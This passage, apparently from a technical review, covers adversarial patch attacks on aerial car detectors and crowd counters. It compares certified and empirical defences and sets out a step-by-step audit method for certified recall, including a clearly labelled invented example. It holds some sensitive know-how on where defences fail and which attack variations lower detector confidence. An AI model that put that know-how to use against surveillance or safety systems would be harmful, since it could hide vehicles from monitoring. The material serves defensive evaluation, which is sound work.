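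Some counting systems produce a density map instead of drawing boxes. The map assigns a value to each part of the image, and the system adds up the values to get the count. *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on five such models, using photographs of crowds. A patch covering 0.31% of the image raised the average error of one model, CSRNet, from 68 to 179 people per image. A printed patch in a shopping centre made some models' counts far too high and others' close to zero.

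Their defence keeps 45 random pixels and blanks the rest, and they retrain the models on such images. CSRNet's error under the same attack then fell to 138, while its error on clean images rose to 75. Their theorem concerns how far the highest points of two density maps coincide and does not limit the error in the count, although they call the defence certified. They measured the improvement against their own attack. Certifying a count is difficult partly because patch certificates for classifiers rely on class labels and probabilities, which a counting model does not produce (*Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting*, 2021).

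The same random views could provide a guarantee for the count. For the 0.31% patch, Wu and colleagues calculate that about 90% of the views contain none of the patch. If the system reported the median count over all views, the patch could move it no further than roughly the 40th or 60th percentile of the clean counts. This bound would be valid but might be very wide, because 45 pixels contain little information about how many people or cars are in a scene.

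### One patch near several cars, and a patch on every roof

Crowding also makes the categories of patch position less distinct. When the bays are at right angles to the row and the image is turned by 45 degrees, the upright boxes of both neighbours extend over the middle of the target's roof, so a single poster there is an over-patch for all three cars. In the row with bays at 45 degrees, the same poster misses the nearest neighbouring box by 0.59 m, or 2 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, and resampling can close that gap.

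If the poster defeats the certificates for all three cars, the guaranteed count falls by three. Guaranteeing that vehicles are present is much easier, because it only requires that, for every position of the poster, at least one car in the scene is certified. Two cars at opposite ends of a car park can provide that guarantee even if each is vulnerable to a poster on its own roof, but a single car with that vulnerability cannot.

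A poster on every roof threatens both tasks because it breaks the assumption of a single patch. Tiling helps only if no tile contains more than one poster, which is impossible in a car park. Xiang and Mittal argue that several patches are more effective than one only if they are close to the target, and therefore to each other, so a defender could treat them as one larger patch. That may be true of an attack on a single object, but a rectangle around all the posters in a car park would also cover most of the cars.

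Another test of DetectorGuard used several patches and a hypothetical detector that finds every object in clean images. Certified recall for over-patches was 8.7% with one patch of 32 by 32 pixels and 3.1% with two of 24 by 24, which have nearly the same total area. The test used 50 photographs and checked only a sixteenth of the possible position pairs for two patches. Checking every pair could lower the 3.1% figure but not raise it. ObjectSeeker's result with two patches was similarly low.

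In the row at 45 degrees with a poster on every roof, the gaps between posters are 21 pixels wide at 0.1 m per pixel. DetectorGuard's features depend on areas 33 pixels wide, so every feature at the same height in the image as the posters would include part of at least one. ObjectSeeker could still use a horizontal mask, but with several rows of cars, only cars at the outer edge of the car park could remain partly in view. If the detector recognised one of them, the system would detect that vehicles were present, but it could not guarantee how many.

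## Defences without a guarantee

Most published certificates fail for a 15-pixel car, and none covers a full car park with a patch on every car roof. Teams that must run a detector on such images can still use empirical defences. Some train the detector to tolerate patches, and others remove patches from the image before detection.

### Training a detector to tolerate patches

ARMOR, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, is designed for sites with only a few hundred labelled images. It uses the hand-drawn boxes to black out the background, so that the detector has to learn from the cars themselves. It also uses the boxes to centre a random patch on each car, with new pixels in every pass through the data.

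Training starts with ordinary backgrounds, continues with blanked ones and ends with a mixture. Without the final phase, the detector tends to classify anything that isn't black as a car. AP on clean images was 0.64 before that phase, and the mixture restored it to 1.00.

The main test used video frames from a camera above one street, with 780 for training and the last 63 for testing. The table gives the YOLOv3 detector's mean confidence in the labelled cars. "Fine-tuned" means the detector was trained on the same site without blanking or patches.

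| Test | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, attacker unaware of the defence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, patch optimised for the model under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Drone over a car park, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone, attacker unaware of the defence | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone, patch optimised for the model under test | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
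| Street, printed patch, attacker unaware | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch, attacker unaware | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ARMOR kept a mean confidence of 0.62 against the patch optimised for it, while the alternatives scored between 0.14 and 0.30. PAD, randomised smoothing and a defence based on JPEG compression were tested against a patch made for the fine-tuned detector underneath them, so a patch made for each complete defence might have lowered their scores further.

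Blanking the background seems to matter most. Adding random patches to the fine-tuned model's training raised confidence under the optimised attack from 0.14 to 0.25, adding the blanked phase raised it to 0.59, and adding the mixture raised it to 0.62.

Wang and colleagues then varied the attack. The most effective change was starting the optimisation from random pixels instead of from a patch that had worked on the undefended model. This cut ARMOR's mean confidence to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. They report the changes one at a time, so a combination might lower the confidence further. ARMOR also kept a confidence of 0.78 against patches laid around the car, but nobody had optimised those patches against it, because doing so would have taken over 600 times as much computation as for a roof patch.

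### What the confidence scores leave out

Mean confidence may exaggerate ARMOR's advantage because it doesn't measure recall. Under the patch optimised for it, the fine-tuned detector had a mean confidence of 0.14 but an AP of 0.95, while ARMOR's AP was 0.97. AP depends on how boxes are ranked, so most cars must still have scored higher than the false detections. On this street, a much lower confidence threshold would have recovered most of the cars without ARMOR. That threshold might produce many false detections elsewhere, but adjusting it is worth trying before retraining anything.

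The printed patches came from an attacker who did not know about the defence, so the score of 0.75 is little evidence of how it would perform against one who did. In the toy-car test, which used pull-back motors to create motion blur, ARMOR was also less confident than the fine-tuned model when there was no patch, at 0.65 compared with 0.95. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR relies more heavily on the car's own appearance, which blur changes.

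ARMOR teaches a detector to disregard the shadow and the road around a car, which could also be a problem for small targets, because a car of 90 pixels gives the detector little to work with. The tests include no satellite images. They used a street camera, which was probably close enough for each car to cover far more than 90 pixels.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and try to clean the image first. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually varied, and uses a neural network to complete the patch's outline. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that Jedi finds 90% of patches on average.

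PAD, by Jing and colleagues, needs no training. It measures how well each small window of the image predicts its neighbours and how much recompressing the image changes each area. A patch should stand out on both measures because it is mostly unrelated to its surroundings and may have been compressed differently. PAD then discards isolated flagged spots, matches the remaining flagged areas to outlines from a general segmentation model, and blacks out the matching regions.

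On photographs of pedestrians, PAD found 86% of the copies of one printable patch, and Jedi found 29%. PAD's detection rate for six natural-looking patches ranged from 31% to 81%. Jing and colleagues attribute some of the misses to patches on small, distant people. Jedi scored much lower here than in the survey, possibly because its thresholds depend on the expected images and patches.

SAC is the only one of the three with published results on satellite images. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network to mark patch pixels and then expanded its output to a full square. They tested it on xView with one 50 by 50 pixel patch placed at random in each image. The table gives mean AP in per cent.

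| Defence | No attack | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker targets the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| JPEG compression | 23.3 | 19.3 | 11.2 |
| Spatial smoothing | 21.8 | 16.2 | 11.0 |
| Smoothing only where brightness changes abruptly | 19.1 | 11.9 | 8.2 |
| Training on attacked images | 22.2 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| SAC | 27.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

SAC's result is impressive, but at xView's resolution of 0.3 m per pixel, the patch would be 15 m wide. The patch disrupted detections across the image, and most vehicles were presumably still visible once SAC had removed it. Removing a poster from a car's roof, however, could black out the whole car, because SAC would fill in a square around the poster, and the smallest square it considered on xView was 25 pixels (7.5 m) wide.

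SAC includes a limited proof that the expanded mask covers the entire patch if the network's mask differs from the true patch by no more than a set fraction of the patch's area. Nothing guarantees that the network will be that accurate, and small patches allow little error. If a mask is one pixel too far to the side, the mismatch is 2% of the area of a patch 100 pixels wide, but 50% for a patch 4 pixels wide.

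### Why a few pixels have no useful texture

At 0.3 m per pixel, the poster covers about 12 pixels, which preserve very little of the pattern these defences are designed to detect. The remainder could look like a sunroof or a windscreen.

There is also too little data to measure. PAD scores neighbouring windows by their mutual information, a measure of how much one set of pixel values reveals about another:

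I = Σ p(u, v) log₂ [p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v))]

Here p(u, v) is the share of corresponding positions at which one window has grey level u and the other has v. If each window contains 12 pixels and no grey level repeats within a window, every pair occurs once. The formula then gives log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, whether the windows show two parts of the same road or a road and a poster. Larger windows give better estimates, but they mix the poster with the car and the road.

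Other steps in PAD also make it less effective against small patches. It keeps the highest-scoring 20% of the image, which is about 210,000 pixels in a frame 1,024 pixels square, and at most 12 of those belong to the poster. The step that removes isolated spots would erase a 4 by 3 region if its filter were 4 pixels wide. The compression signal is weak because a camera records a printed poster and its surroundings in the same file. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this signal may fade for printed patches.

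Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, call the general problem "signal dilution". Their defence, APEX, first runs the detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1, then searches for patches inside each box it finds. This improved results for patches under 32 by 32 pixels in images of people. But APEX discards boxes smaller than 16 by 16 pixels to save time, so it would not search the example car at 0.3 m per pixel unless the software enlarged the image first. It also does not search any car that the detector gives a confidence below 0.1.

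A texture search has better prospects at 0.1 m per pixel, where the poster covers about 100 pixels. Even at that resolution, it finds almost nothing on a plain sheet the colour of the road.

### Restoring the car or labelling the patch

In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (revised September 2025), Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud use a small network to redraw the part of the vehicle that the patch covers. They trained it on drone images from VisDrone with ordinary textures pasted over vehicles, without using any adversarial patches.

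Without the defence, adversarial patches covering a fifth of each vehicle's bounding box hid, on average across seven detectors, 84% of the vehicles found before the patches were added. Plain grey patches hid 53%. The defence reduced the figure for adversarial patches to 59% and added only about 4% to the processing time. Adversarial patches therefore still hid more vehicles from the defended detectors than grey patches hid from the undefended ones. The defence reduced the success rate of grey patches by only about 13% in relative terms.

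Pathak and colleagues did not test attacks on the restoring network. They also left out vehicles that cover less than 0.1% of the image. In a frame 1,024 pixels square, that limit is about 1,050 pixels, so it would exclude the example car at both resolutions. The network can only estimate what lies under the patch, and with so few pixels around the poster to work from, the estimate may not help much.

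Ad_YOLO+, described in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), adds a patch-detection layer to YOLOv5x so that the detector recognises patches as well as objects. It was trained on combined COCO and VisDrone images. In simulated flights, it reduced the success of attacks designed with the defence in mind.

The paper describes part of its robustness as "provable". Training on examples cannot establish that by itself, because a proof has to cover patterns that were not in the training set. To rely on the claim, a reader needs to know which threat model it covers and how the proof accounts for every pattern outside the training set. Patch detectors can also struggle on unfamiliar images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested another detector, NAPGuard, and found that its AP for locating patches was 50%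 lower on high-resolution driving images than on a standard set of pedestrian photographs.

### A proof for a different attack

Randomised smoothing does come with a certificate, but not against patches. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, ran a detector on 2,000 copies of each image, each with different random noise, and took the median of each box coordinate. A small change to the image can shift that median only so far. If ε is the largest permitted change and σ is the strength of the noise, the new median stays between these percentiles of the original results:

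Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With their settings of ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles. The certificate holds if the label cannot change and every box within those limits has an IoU above 0.5 with the labelled one.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, nearly five times the limit. The poster's 12 pixels have 36 colour values, and changing each by 0.06 would reach the limit. The certificate therefore covers almost no visible poster.

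Smoothing also lowered AP on COCO from 48.7% to 32.0% when there was no attack, and certified AP was about 4%. Chiang and colleagues leave patches to future work. In the ARMOR tests, smoothing gave a mean confidence of 0.46 on cars with random, unoptimised roof patches, so it does not appear to be a good empirical defence against patches either.

### Proofs or tested performance

Wang and colleagues object that the few certified defences for detectors have practical limits, since ObjectSeeker breaks down with large or multiple patches and randomised smoothing needs thousands of runs per frame. These objections are serious for small targets. ObjectSeeker's default lines are also too far apart for a 15-pixel car, and finer masks require hundreds of runs. ARMOR adds no computation after training, and its tests included images with more than one patched car.

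Empirical defences are not always faster than certified ones, though. When Wang, Ni and colleagues timed several defences on the same hardware, the certified defence ObjectSeeker took 1.7 to 4.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.2 to 6.1 for PAD and 6.9 to 9.2 for APEX. ObjectSeeker would be slower with the finer masks that a small car needs.

Xiang and colleagues, who developed ObjectSeeker, and Chiang and colleagues both argue for certificates out of concern that heuristic defences repeatedly fail once attackers know how they work. In the xView tests against such attackers, JPEG compression and both kinds of smoothing lost most or all of their benefit, while SAC kept nearly all of its benefit. But Liu and colleagues could test only the strongest attack they had found, and in the ARMOR experiments, a different starting pattern was enough to lower confidence from 0.62 to 0.48.

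Neither argument settles how to defend small cars, because a certificate that covers none of them gives no protection and an empirical score applies only to the attacks that someone tried. Training on partly covered vehicles looks like the best first choice for a team without a usable certificate, because it addresses both plain covers and optimised patterns. Removing patches by their texture is much less promising at 0.3 m per pixel.

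Teams can also combine the two approaches, since ObjectSeeker works with any detector, including one trained with ARMOR. ObjectSeeker's proof still holds with PAD if the software applies ObjectSeeker's masks first and then runs PAD separately on each masked copy. Running PAD first breaks the proof because PAD sets its thresholds from the whole image. A patch could then change which areas PAD blacks out elsewhere, and the masks would not remove that effect.

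### Could robust training raise certified recall?

Training a detector on partly hidden vehicles might raise certified recall by helping it recognise more of the fragments that ObjectSeeker's masks leave visible, but this is a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning a detector on images with random black blocks can improve its results after SAC has removed a patch, but they give no figures and do not measure certified recall.

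ARMOR's results offer some indirect support, since its mean confidence fell only from 0.92 to 0.87 when the cars carried random patches. High confidence is useful because ObjectSeeker discards low-scoring boxes from masked images. ARMOR's blanked backgrounds also resemble the large black areas in those images.

The resemblance is only partial, because ARMOR covers the middle of the car and leaves both ends visible, whereas ObjectSeeker's masks may leave only a few columns at one end. The poor result under motion blur suggests that ARMOR's detector may perform poorly on cars that look different from those in training. If the detector learned to treat anything beside a black area as a car, it could also produce many false boxes on the masked images.

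A more direct approach would be to blank everything on one side of a random line through each car during training, while keeping the full box as the correct answer. This would train the detector on the kind of fragments that ObjectSeeker produces and teach it to outline the whole car from one end. Some training images should show empty road beside a blanked area, so that the detector does not learn to report a car wherever there is a mask.

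## Testing a certified aerial detector and reporting the result

To find out whether training on partly hidden vehicles raises certified recall, a team could certify its detector on overhead images before and after the training. A buyer can use the same test to audit a supplier's claim. The steps should come in this order, so that nobody can adjust the patch or the settings after seeing the result:

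1. State the largest patch in metres, the number of patches and where they may lie.
2. Fix the ground sample distance and every processing step, then convert the patch to pixels.
3. Choose labelled images with enough targets of the relevant size.
4. Fix the detector's settings and measure recall with no patch.
5. Measure the occlusion ceiling on the finished system, including the software that merges boxes from different tiles.
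6. Run the certification procedure for every permitted patch position.
7. Report the result by target size, patch location and density, with the false alarms and the computation.

### Fixing the patch and the processing

A tester can convert a patch size in metres to pixels for any camera, given the ground sample distance. "Resolution" is too vague here because it can mean either the number of pixels in an image or the ground that each pixel covers. Hartnett and colleagues use it in both senses, for their 512-pixel tiles and for the 30 cm pixels of xView.

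The processing includes anything the image supplier did. Lam and colleagues explain that xView's images are orthorectified (warped to fit a map) and pan-sharpened (made by combining a sharp black-and-white image with a coarser colour one). Both steps resample the image, so the effect of a real poster would spread to nearby pixels before the defender receives the image. Pasting a patch onto the published image does not reproduce this spread. The certified region has to include it, because the defender cannot mask the original pixels before they are resampled.

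### Choosing test images

The table compares four widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Ground sample distance | Target size | Density | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA-v2.0 | 0.1–4.5 m, known for 30% of images | 77% of objects are 10–50 pixels tall | 159 objects per image on average, up to 1,000 in a 1,024-pixel crop | Boxes that turn with the object |
| VisDrone | Varies with the drone and its height | Varies | 41 objects per image on average | Upright boxes |
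| xView | 0.3 m | From 10 pixels | About 700 objects per km² | Upright boxes |
| COWC | 0.15 m | Cars of 24–48 pixels | 275 cars per km² across ten test scenes, 6,600 in another | A point at the centre of each car |

xView is the natural choice for the example car at 0.3 m per pixel. *cofga* (2021) reports that xView contains about 280,000 vehicles, and that its boxes include pixels outside the object and overlap in crowded scenes. Loose boxes make certification easier because more of a detection counts as lying on the car.

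The finer resolution is harder to match. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) describes DOTA-v2.0, which includes airborne images of Rotterdam at 0.1 m per pixel. Some were taken at an angle of about 45 degrees, so a test of overhead detection should leave them out. COWC comes close to the finer resolution, but Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues (2016), in *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars*, labelled only the centre of each car and scored their detector with fixed boxes 48 pixels wide. The example car, at 30 by 12 pixels, would fill only 16% of such a box. With those boxes as labels, a detection lying entirely on the road could count as finding the car, so someone needs to draw boxes that fit the cars.

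VisDrone is a poor fit for a patch whose size is stated in metres. Its images come from several types of drone, as Shrestha and colleagues note, so they have no single scale. A tester could estimate the scale from the length of a typical car, but car lengths vary and the error would carry over to the patch size. The number of objects is also uncertain. *FSDC-DETR* (2026) gives an average of 40.7 per image, or about 415,000 in total, while Ding and colleagues list 54,200 for the same number of images.

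AI-TOD-v2 has suitably small objects, which average 12.7 pixels, with 86% under 16 pixels. However, *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022) explains that the original AI-TOD consists of crops from DOTA, VisDrone, xView and other collections. The dataset therefore mixes ground sample distances, and a detector trained on one of those collections may already have seen some of the test images.

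Certification requires labels, but the organisers of DOTA and xView withhold them for their official test images, as Ding and colleagues and *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) report. A tester therefore has to set aside some of the labelled images, and should choose ones from different places than the training images. Mundhenk and colleagues, for example, took their Utah training images from the Salt Lake City area and their final test scenes from outside it.

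The labels also need checking. In xView, a batch passed expert review if at least 75% of its boxes matched the experts' and it included at least 95% of the experts' boxes. Lam and colleagues also report that annotators sometimes labelled a group of objects as one. A box with no car in it counts as a car the detector failed to certify, and a missing label makes a correct detection count as a false alarm. Carefully relabelling a few hundred test cars may be better than using thousands of doubtful labels.

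### Clean recall and the ceiling

The tester should choose the confidence threshold and the defence's other settings on separate images, then keep them fixed. Xiang and colleagues chose settings for ObjectSeeker that reduced clean performance by about 1% on a validation set, and other randomly chosen validation sets led to the same settings. Because certified recall rises with clean recall, a buyer should compare two systems at the same clean recall.

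The clean test, the occlusion ceiling and the certificate must all use the same detection criterion. Otherwise, a system can certify a car that the clean test counted as missed. With a single criterion, the ceiling also helps check the software. Every certified car must remain detected under every neutral cover the threat model allows, so if the detector misses one under an allowed grey rectangle, there is a mistake in the test or the proof.

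Attacking the certified cars with optimised patches is another good check. If any attack within the threat model succeeds, the certificate is wrong, perhaps because the proof covers only one tile and the merging software later deletes the box.

### Why every patch position matters

An attacker can choose the worst position for the defender, so one unchecked position is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose a patch of 5 by 4 pixels can hide the example car, imaged at 0.3 m per pixel, at only one of the 171 positions where the patch touches the car's box. A random sample of three positions would miss that position 98% of the time.

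Testing only a sample of the cars is fine, because each car that passes still has a proof and the sample gives an estimate of how many others would pass. If the tester samples patch positions instead, none of the cars has a proof, and the estimated pass rate can only fall as the tester checks more positions.

A tester can still group positions, because a certificate for a large region also covers every patch that fits inside it. A 3 by 3 block of neighbouring positions of the 5 by 4 patch fits inside a region of 7 by 6 pixels, so the tester can check 21 regions instead of 171 positions. Some safe cars will fail certification, however, because a region can cover 42 of the car's 90 pixels, while the patch covers at most 20.

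ObjectSeeker allows grouping without this loss. Its certification result depends only on which masks remove the patch, and many positions share the same set of masks. In a 512-pixel tile with the default 30 lines each way, a 5 by 4 patch has 258,572 possible positions, which form only 3,600 groups. Checking one position from each group proves the result for every position in that tile.

The same idea might make it feasible to check every pair of patch positions in each image for the two-patch test, where Xiang and colleagues checked only a sample. They used ten lines in each direction, which gives at most 441 groups of positions for one patch and about 97,000 pairs of groups for two.

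### What to report

The report should give certified recall separately for each range of target sizes. *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* uses ranges of 2–8, 8–16, 16–32 and 32–64 pixels, which would also work here. The report should also say how it measures size. The example car is 9.5 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel and 28.5 at 0.1 m if size is the square root of its area. Ding and colleagues instead use the height of the upright box, which would make the same car 6 or 15 pixels at 0.3 m, depending on which way it faces.

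Percentages computed from only a few objects are unreliable. *TOGBench* skips several of its measures for any class with fewer than 50 matched detections, and a similar minimum would be sensible for each size range. Even with 50 independent cars, a certified recall of 35% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

The report should also separate results by patch location, with figures for over-patches, close-patches and far-patches. If the certificate covers only a poster at the centre of the roof, the report should include that limit.

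Ding and colleagues group objects by density, using the distance to the nearest object of the same class: under 10 pixels, 10 to 50, and 50 or more. Metres would be better for comparing images, since 10 pixels is 3 m at one of the example's resolutions and 1 m at the other. Crowded scenes are easy to leave out of tests. For example, Woo and Lee omitted a car park from their digital tests because the cars were so close together that their patches interfered with one another.

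The report should also state the detection criterion, including the value of T, and whether one box can count for two cars.

False alarms should be reported per square kilometre, at the same settings that produced the certified recall, because detectors with similar precision can have very different false alarm rates. Mundhenk and colleagues found 250 of 260 cars in ten scenes covering 0.94 km², with a precision of 92.6%, which implies 20 false alarms, or 21 per km². A different network, described in *Simultaneous x, y Pixel Estimation and Feature Extraction for Multiple Small Objects* (2019), found 616 of 625 cars in one crowded COWC scene, with 43 false alarms. Its precision was almost the same, at 93.5%, but the scene covers only 0.094 km², so the rate was about 456 per km². An analyst searching open country would care much more about the rate per square kilometre than about precision.

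Finally, a report should give the number of detector runs for the whole scene. Ding and colleagues cut images into 1,024-pixel tiles that start every 824 pixels. A scene 10,000 pixels on each side then needs 144 tiles, or 17,424 runs with ObjectSeeker's default settings. With 512-pixel tiles and a 20% overlap, the same scene needs 75,625 runs. The larger tiles need fewer runs but place the lines twice as far apart, so fewer small cars can pass certification.

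### An invented audit

Suppose a supplier tests a detector on 1,000 labelled cars against one roof-sized patch anywhere in the image. The numbers are invented.

| | All cars | 8–16 pixels | 16–32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Found with no patch | 920 | 540 | 380 |
| Found under the worst neutral cover | 700 | 350 | 350 |
| Certified | 350 | 30 | 320 |

The supplier could describe the 350 certified cars in three ways:

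- **35% of all cars.** This is certified recall, and it tells the buyer what share of the cars in similar scenes would have a guarantee. It is the figure to use when comparing products.
- **38% of the cars found with no patch.** This tells the buyer how much of the detector's normal performance is guaranteed under attack. It can flatter a poor detector, because one that found only 400 cars and certified the same 350 would score 88%.
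- **50% of the ceiling.** This tells the buyer how far the proof gets with the cars that a plain cover cannot hide. It is useful for deciding what to improve, but it says nothing about the 300 cars that are already out of reach.

Of those 300, the detector misses 80 with no patch and another 220 under a plain cover. The other 350 uncertified cars may or may not be safe from an optimised pattern.

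The size columns matter more than the overall percentages. Certified recall is 5% for the smaller cars and 80% for the larger ones, so a buyer with satellite images at 0.3 m per pixel should expect about 5%. The supplier could test 900 larger cars and 100 smaller ones and raise the overall certified recall to 72.5% without changing the detector.

A better proof might help considerably with the smaller cars, because 320 of them are still detected under a plain cover but have no certificate. Only 30 of the larger cars are in that position, so further gains there would have to come mainly from a detector that detects covered cars more reliably.

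### How certain the percentages are

A certificate for a given car and image involves no sampling error. The uncertainty is whether the tested cars represent others. Cars in one scene share the same light, camera and road surface, and repeated views of one car are even more alike. The printed-patch results in Woo and Lee's paper come from 7,351 video frames, but these amount to less than five minutes of video at 25 frames per second and show only three vehicles.

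The tester can estimate a confidence interval for certified recall by resampling whole scenes. The tester draws scenes at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, then recalculates certified recall from all the cars in them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. If the data consist of many views of a few vehicles, the tester should resample vehicles instead.

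If the 1,000 invented cars were independent, the margin of error around 35% would be about 3 points either way. If they instead came from 20 scenes of 50 cars, with a correlation of 0.1 between cars in the same scene, the variance would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, and the margin would grow to about 7 points.

Resampling cannot make up for having very few vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues had three in their simulated test set, so one resample in nine consisted of a single vehicle repeated three times. In their physical test, one of the seven camera positions accounted for most of the effect. The average drop in confidence across all seven was 0.024, with a 95% interval that just excluded zero, but the other six positions showed almost no drop, averaging 0.003. Recalculating the result with each scene left out in turn would show whether it depends on a single scene.

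A different calculation applies when someone tries an attack n times and never succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives the upper bound

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − α. With α = 0.05 and n = 21, this gives the bound of 0.133 for the toy-vehicle test. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 trials, and below 1% takes 299. The bound applies only to the attack that was tried, under the conditions of the test, so even thousands of failed attacks do not amount to a certificate.

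### Signs that a claim is weaker than it sounds

- The patch size is a percentage of the image. How many metres wide is the patch at the ground sample distance in use?
- The headline figure is for far-patches. What is certified recall when the patch is on the car?
- One average covers targets of every size. What is the figure for cars of 8–16 pixels, and how many were there?
- The percentage leaves out cars that the detector missed with no patch. What share of all labelled cars has a certificate?
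- Any overlap counts as a detection. Could a neighbouring car's box satisfy the guarantee?
- The tester sampled patch positions. What proves that the remaining positions are safe?
- The report gives no false-alarm rate. How many false alarms per square kilometre occur at the settings used for certification?
- The test used thousands of frames. How many different vehicles and scenes did they show?
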